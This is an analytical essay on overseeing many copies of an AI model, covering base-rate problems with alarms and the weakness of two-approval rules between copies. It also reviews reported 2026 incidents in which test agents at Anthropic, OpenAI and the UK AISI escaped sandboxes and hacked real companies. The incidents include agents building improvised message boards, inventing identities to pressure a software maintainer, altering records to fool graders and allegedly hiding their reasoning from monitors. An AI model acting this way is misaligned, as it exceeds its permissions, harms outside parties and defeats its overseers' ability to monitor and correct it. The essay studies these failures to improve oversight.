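Monitoring and vetting also have a problem that better management won't fix. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, about the size of the select agent programme, and 10 of them are planning harm. Suppose it also has a remarkably good test, which catches 90% of bad actors and wrongly flags only 1% of honest people.

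It flags 9 of the 10 bad actors. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100 people. So there are about 109 alarms, and 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%, are real. In general, if a share *b* of the population is bad, the test catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

*d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the base rate *b*. If only one of the 10,000 people is a bad actor, which may be closer to the truth for anthrax, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. With 10 bad actors, the organisation would have to get its false alarm rate below about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

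A second test can help. If it has the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag about 8 of the 9 bad actors and 1 of the 100 honest people, so nearly 90% of those who fail both are guilty. But tests of human trustworthiness are rarely independent. Someone who is nervous in one interview will probably be nervous in the next.

Meanwhile, 100 honest people are under suspicion. Some will lose their access for months, a few may resign, and the rest of the staff will learn to keep their troubles to themselves. This can easily do an organisation more harm than the ten would have done, so most organisations choose to flag fewer people and accept that they will miss some real threats.

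### Ten thousand copies

If the staff were instead 10,000 copies of an AI system, half of them could share a harmful tendency, either because they run the same version of a model or because the tendency appears only in the kind of work they do. The same test would then flag 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful copies and 50 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
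|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 AI copies | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The test is the same, but an alarm that was probably false before is now almost certainly correct. A security team with long experience of human staff has rightly learned that most alarms are false, so it might make the serious mistake of dismissing the first few hundred.

The total number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm. The team should expect about 100 alarms if no copy has the tendency and about 4,550 if half of the copies do. It can therefore tell that something is wrong with the system without working out which alarms are genuine.

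This is too optimistic in one respect, because the test tends to make the same mistake on copies that share a tendency. Suppose the model has a harmless habit that looks like theft, such as copying files to a temporary folder before editing them. Thousands of copies will set off the alarm at once, and the total will look the same as if they were stealing. Someone has to read a sample of the alarms to find out what the copies were doing.

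Copies of a model can also share missed detections, which is more dangerous. If a test has an independent 10% chance of missing each of ten human spies, it will almost never miss all ten. For copies of one model, a 10% miss rate might instead mean a 10% chance that the test cannot detect this particular tendency, in which case it misses every copy.

### Vetting one model instead of ten thousand people

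An employer that vets 10,000 people expects to find a few bad ones, say 10, and remove them. Vetting 10,000 copies of one model is closer to all or nothing, because their weights are identical. If a company believes there is a 0.1% chance that its model has a harmful tendency, the expected number of harmful copies is also 10. But every copy would share the tendency, so there is a 99.9% chance that none are harmful and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are.

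An organisation can function with ten dishonest employees, and most large ones presumably do. The dishonest employees get in each other's way, some are incompetent, and the honest majority notices some of what they do. With 10,000 copies of a harmful model, there is no honest majority to notice, unless the company also has people or other models doing the same work.

On the other hand, a company can afford to vet one model far more thoroughly than any employer could vet each member of its staff, because it can spend on a single investigation what it would have spread over 10,000. Laboratories have to renew their checks on staff because a person who was trustworthy at 30 may be bitter and in debt at 45, whereas a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. But a copy of the model can still behave differently when it reads something new, and each new model needs the whole investigation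 again.

False alarms also do much less harm. Pausing a copy while somebody reads its log takes a little time and doesn't ruin a career, so a company can, and probably should, investigate alarms even when only 8% of them are real.

An employer who catches a thief can dismiss that person and keep the rest of the staff, but a company that finds a harmful tendency in one copy of an AI model has to assume that the other copies share it. The safe response is to withdraw the model everywhere, as the health department closed the whole Fort Detrick laboratory. By then the company may depend on the model for most of its work, and will have strong reasons to call the problem an isolated case. It would be sensible to decide beforehand what evidence would justify withdrawing the model.

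### Two signatures from one model

Shared weights do the most damage to rules that require two approvals. Take the 10,000 staff with 10 bad actors and pick two people at random to approve a transfer. The chance that both are bad is

10/10,000 × 9/9,999 ≈ 0.0000009

or about one in 1.1 million. If both approvers are copies of the model with a 0.1% chance of a harmful tendency, the chance that both are harmful is one in 1,000. The company has gone through the motions of a second approval and gained almost nothing against this danger. If half the copies are affected, as in the table, a random pair will both be harmful about a quarter of the time.

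The human figure overstates the protection, since a thief doesn't have to accept a partner assigned at random. He may choose a friend, or a colleague who signs whatever is put on the desk. Still, much of the protection in a two-person rule comes from the risk of recruiting an accomplice. Only nine of the thief's 9,999 colleagues are also dishonest, so nearly everyone he sounds out will be honest, and one of them may report him.

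Copies of a model may not need to communicate to cooperate. If one copy would make a harmful request under certain conditions, another may approve it for the same reasons, without any message between them that a monitor could catch or any conspiracy that investigators could find.

A second copy can catch slips that vary from run to run, such as a mistyped account number, and it can help if it sees different information or has a narrower task. But protecting against a shared tendency requires a different second approver. Another company's model is an improvement, though models trained on similar data in similar ways may have similar faults. Suppose each of two models has a 0.1% chance of a harmful tendency. If the chances are independent, both will have it one time in a million, but if the second has a 20% chance of having it whenever the first does, both will have it one time in 5,000.

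A human reviewer is even less like the agent, but a person who approves requests all day stops reading them, as the users of Anthropic's coding agent did. The company therefore has to save human approval for the few actions it could not undo, such as sending a model's weights outside, deleting the backups or changing the monitoring system. For routine work it can rely on fixed limits, such as a cap on the size of a payment, which do not share the agent's tendencies.

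## What AI systems did when their containment failed in 2026

Between April and July 2026, containment failed during tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the AI models being tested attacked real companies or people without permission. All three organisations published accounts of what happened, so readers can check the predictions of both analogies against actual failures.

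### An open path to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. In each, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left a path to the internet open, even though the instructions said that everything was simulated and there was no internet access.

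The incidents involved three different models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It did this in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

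Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable. It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

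The third model, an unreleased research version, couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the machine was real and not part of the exercise, and stopped on its own.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model behaved best, but it warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. Even if newer models were no more likely to stop, the one model that stopped would have a one-in-three chance of being the newest.

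Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't show how often a model will use an open path once it finds one, because Anthropic does not say how many of the models found one. Detection was also poor. The earliest incident dates from April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of the three until the review in late July. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Once staff started looking, they identified all three by the next day.

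### A repair, and another way out

The OpenAI incident was more serious. In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never meant to release. The test environment had no direct internet connection. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to look for them.

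According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, some agents in training were given tasks in May that they could not complete because the files they needed were online and they had no access. One of them left a note in the internal service asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time.

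On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. Investigators then found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, spent two days closing the routes it knew about, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

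By the next day, agents had built a new message board and were reaching the internet again through another previously unknown flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July, after Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In a separate run that day, another model found material left behind by an earlier agent and used it to give itself administrator access.

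Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's outside review of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Task difficulty was a major factor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in.

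OpenAI's training had made such behaviour more likely. Agents sometimes completed a training task by breaking into parts of the environment they were not supposed to touch, and the automatic scoring rewarded them for it. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The model was also being trained during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were available.

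### Attacks without an escape, and an escape on request

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and no sandbox had failed. None of the agents tried to break into the institute's other systems.

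In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, about 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other one, about 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

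AISI says this was not an escape, and the agents did stay inside the sandbox. But containment also covers a system's effects, and these went well beyond what the institute intended. It had relied on limits it never stated, since nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for downloads or not to deceive people.

In an earlier case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox, and the model did so, then took further steps that Anthropic hadn't asked for. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that an Anthropic researcher found out from an email the model sent while the researcher was having lunch in a park. Because Anthropic requested the escape, it shows only that the model was able to get out. The additional steps are better evidence of how the model behaves, since the instruction to leave the sandbox didn't permit it to do whatever it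 liked outside.

Anthropic has also measured how often a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, tries to escape its sandbox. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the model tried in 1.5% of runs in tests that it could solve only by escaping, and left the task unsolved in the rest. This is strong evidence against the idea that a capable system will always try to escape. But a company that runs the model many times could still see an attempt. If each run independently has a 1.5% chance of an attempt, the chance of at least one is 78% over 100 runs and 99% over 300.

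### From September to December

The July incidents were a small part of a larger problem. By late September, according to Mills, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an evaluator would find problematic. The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some episodes come from exercises in which testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it is not a count of escapes. Most of the episodes had done no known harm. But some took place outside testing, and the cases that had recently become public included a breach of an Australian government website and the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

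Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

The most alarming claims, and the hardest to check, appeared in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow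 down or hold back. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could delay releases. The sources are anonymous and describe no particular incident, so their claims can't be used to judge either analogy. If they are right about the hidden reasoning, the newest models resemble Wiener's bluffing devil more closely than anything in the July disclosures does.

### Faulty test environments

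The simplest explanation is that people built bad sandboxes. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. People had left a path out of the sandbox open, told the model it was closed, and instructed the model to attack something. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments for both companies' incidents.

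Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure. In her view, OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically isolate their safety systems. OpenAI's procedures were also weak. Its staff had warnings in May, June and early July, and restarted the tests two days after discovering that the service was compromised. Booth also reports that OpenAI did not monitor test runs by default.

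A later OpenAI experiment gives this explanation some support. When its models took ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the infrastructure fell, sometimes by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

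All this explains why there were gaps and why they stayed open for so long, but not what the models did with them. A pathogen in Anthropic's test environment would not have scanned 9,000 machines. The flaws that OpenAI's models used in July were previously unknown and were in another company's software. They came from human error, as nearly all security flaws do, but an ordinary check of OpenAI's settings would not have found them.

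### Systems acting as opponents

Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, pointed out that models from several developers had hacked out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked (Fortune, 2026). If human contractors had done the same, few people would blame poor network settings.

The models did much of what the adversary analogy predicts. They looked for gaps, shared what they learned, and found another way out when OpenAI closed the first. OpenAI also found that some models had tried to erase or alter their own records so that the automatic grader would not detect their cheating. The agent in AISI's worst case lied to real people and hid what it had done.

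The repair in early July is perhaps the best evidence. When OpenAI closed the first route, it accidentally tested whether its agents would respond to a change in the barrier, and they escaped again within about a day of the restart. But the test was not conclusive, because agents might have found the second flaw even if the first had stayed open. The research model had also trained while the earlier route existed, so it may have kept a habit of trying that service without working out anything new about the barrier.

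The models also aimed their deception mainly at the software that graded them, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. They discussed their attempts openly in written reasoning that OpenAI could read, and the attempts that OpenAI observed did not affect the records its monitors used. No model in Anthropic's three incidents tried to copy itself elsewhere, which would be an obvious step for a system trying to escape.

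### Problem-solvers with no wish to be free

The models' search for ways through barriers does not imply that they wanted to be outside. A system that treats everything in its surroundings as material for solving its task will treat a barrier the same way. OpenAI describes its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. AISI says its agents acted as they did to complete their task. Anthropic saw no evidence in any of its runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

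The message-board figures fit this explanation well. Nearly all of the discussion came from agents whose tasks nobody had ever solved, whereas an agent that wanted freedom would want it whether or not its task was solvable. Anthropic also thinks it likely that Claude would never have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope, and a clearer prompt would do little to stop an agent that was determined to escape.

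Of the three explanations, this one fits the published cases best, but it can make the models sound more innocent than they were. Impossible tasks are only part of the cause, because AISI found that agents went beyond the exercise in some runs even when they had the information to solve it as intended. Mistaken beliefs are also only part of the cause, because Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real, and agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that they were going beyond their task.

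An agent that breaks containment only to solve its task is still an adversary to the sandbox designer, because it responds to the barrier for as long as the barrier stands between it and the answer. But operators can reduce its reasons for trying. They can remove impossible tasks, state clearly what is out of bounds, and let the agent report that it is stuck without being scored lower. These measures would not help against a system that simply wanted to leave.

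The pathogen analogy also applies to training. OpenAI rewarded runs that succeeded, including some that had used an unauthorised route, and its models came to look for ways out more often, though OpenAI had not set out to teach them this. Tolerance of alcohol seems to have spread among the bacteria in the Melbourne hospitals in much the same way. The models' habit came from blind selection, and a system that could plan then used it.

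### Scoring the two analogies

The table compares what happened with what each analogy predicted. "Mixed" means that the evidence points both ways.

| Question | What happened in 2026 | Pathogen analogy | Adversary analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do breaches occur? | Anthropic's models used a path that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's found three different flaws in one service. | Mixed | Mostly right |
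| How much does each added barrier help? | OpenAI's agents got through several layers in turn. One misunderstanding undid Anthropic's isolation. | Mixed | Right |
| Are tests representative? | Models behaved much worse in tests than they did with the safeguards used in products. | Wrong | Mixed |
| What part do staff play? | Staff made mistakes and let warnings pass. People also stopped some attacks, and an agent tried to deceive an outsider. | Mostly right | Mixed |
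| What happens after a breach or a repair? | OpenAI's agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. | Wrong | Right, in one case |

Anthropic's incidents began like a laboratory accident, with an error that nobody checked. But the models used the open path mostly when they were stuck, which a microbe would not do. OpenAI's three flaws were all in the service that its agents were allowed to use. That location fits the weaker version of the adversary analogy, in which breaches cluster at the gaps that are easiest to find. But traffic alone could also explain it, since every agent used that service every day, so the location only partly supports the analogy.

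On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet and got past the network controls too. Multiplying the failure rates of these layers would have made this sequence seem almost impossible. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls, which is sound advice under either analogy. Anthropic's case is closer to the SARS leak in Beijing, where staff trusted a safeguard that nobody had properly checked.

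The worst behaviour disclosed in 2026 happened in tests, whereas the adversary analogy predicts that a system will behave well when it thinks it is being tested and worse in real use. The behaviour in tests was worse partly because the testers had switched safeguards off and asked for attacks. But Mythos 5 also used its belief that it was in a simulation as a reason to do something it had already called unacceptable. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may therefore do real damage. AISI still doesn't know how far its agents believed that their targets were fictional.

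As biosafety officers would expect, people mattered mostly because they misconfigured environments, misjudged alarms and sometimes caught problems that automated systems had not detected. How long a breach lasted depended largely on who was watching. AISI noticed its incident three days after the behaviour began and contained it within about an hour, while some of Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for months. The adversary analogy predicts that a system will try to manipulate people as well as software. This happened in AISI's case, though the target was a stranger, and no member of staff is known to have helped a model get out. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being alert.

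An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes but could not patch everything a creative AI might do. The July incident is consistent with this, but there is only one well-documented case of a repair followed by a new breach. A fair test would need several such cases and an estimate of how often agents find new flaws when nobody has repaired anything.

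### Why the record may mislead

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which the model is told to break into something. A model that breaks into the wrong company during such a test has gone too far with something its testers asked it to do. It is much less clear what the same model would do if it found a locked file while working on a company's accounts.

The testers had also weakened the models' safeguards. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), both companies remove some safeguards for these tests, including ones that would make a model likely to refuse to exploit a flaw. They do this because the tests would otherwise measure the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. But Anthropic's models kept their safety training, so the incidents don't just show what happens when a company removes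 every restraint.

Impossible tasks and long runs raise the rate further, and OpenAI gave some of its agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. Together, these conditions probably make breaches look much more common than they are in ordinary use. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured gives a rough idea of how much the set-up can matter, although it applies to a single test. Even if the same ratio held elsewhere, a company whose models did a hundred times as much ordinary work as testing could still see as many breaches in that work as in the tests.

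According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. They expect later incidents to be less severe because the company has better controls and the testing was unusual. They may be right about severity, but this kind of behaviour was probably not unique to one test at one company. Two independent testers had reported further cases by early August, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

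Voluntary disclosure distorts the record in the opposite direction. Booth reports that the laws in California and New York require a company to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's incident fell far below these thresholds, so the company could have kept it quiet. Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing old records. A developer that has never done such a review can truthfully say it knows of no breaches, so the companies with the most recorded incidents may be those that searched most thoroughly.

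Companies also choose how to describe the incidents they disclose. Anthropic has an interest in calling its incidents operational failures, because a network setting is easier to fix than a model. OpenAI has an interest in stressing that its research model was never meant for release. Neither description is false, and both companies brought in outside reviewers, but the public still depends on the companies for most of the evidence.

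Concealed breaches are the hardest gap to fill, because the record contains only breaches that somebody noticed. In many of these, investigators could read the reasoning the model had written out. A system that hid both its escape and its reasons would not appear in the record, just as a careful theft of a bacterial culture would not appear in a laboratory's inventory. The models in the July cases made little effort to hide from people, but those cases don't reveal how many others, if any, tried harder and succeeded.
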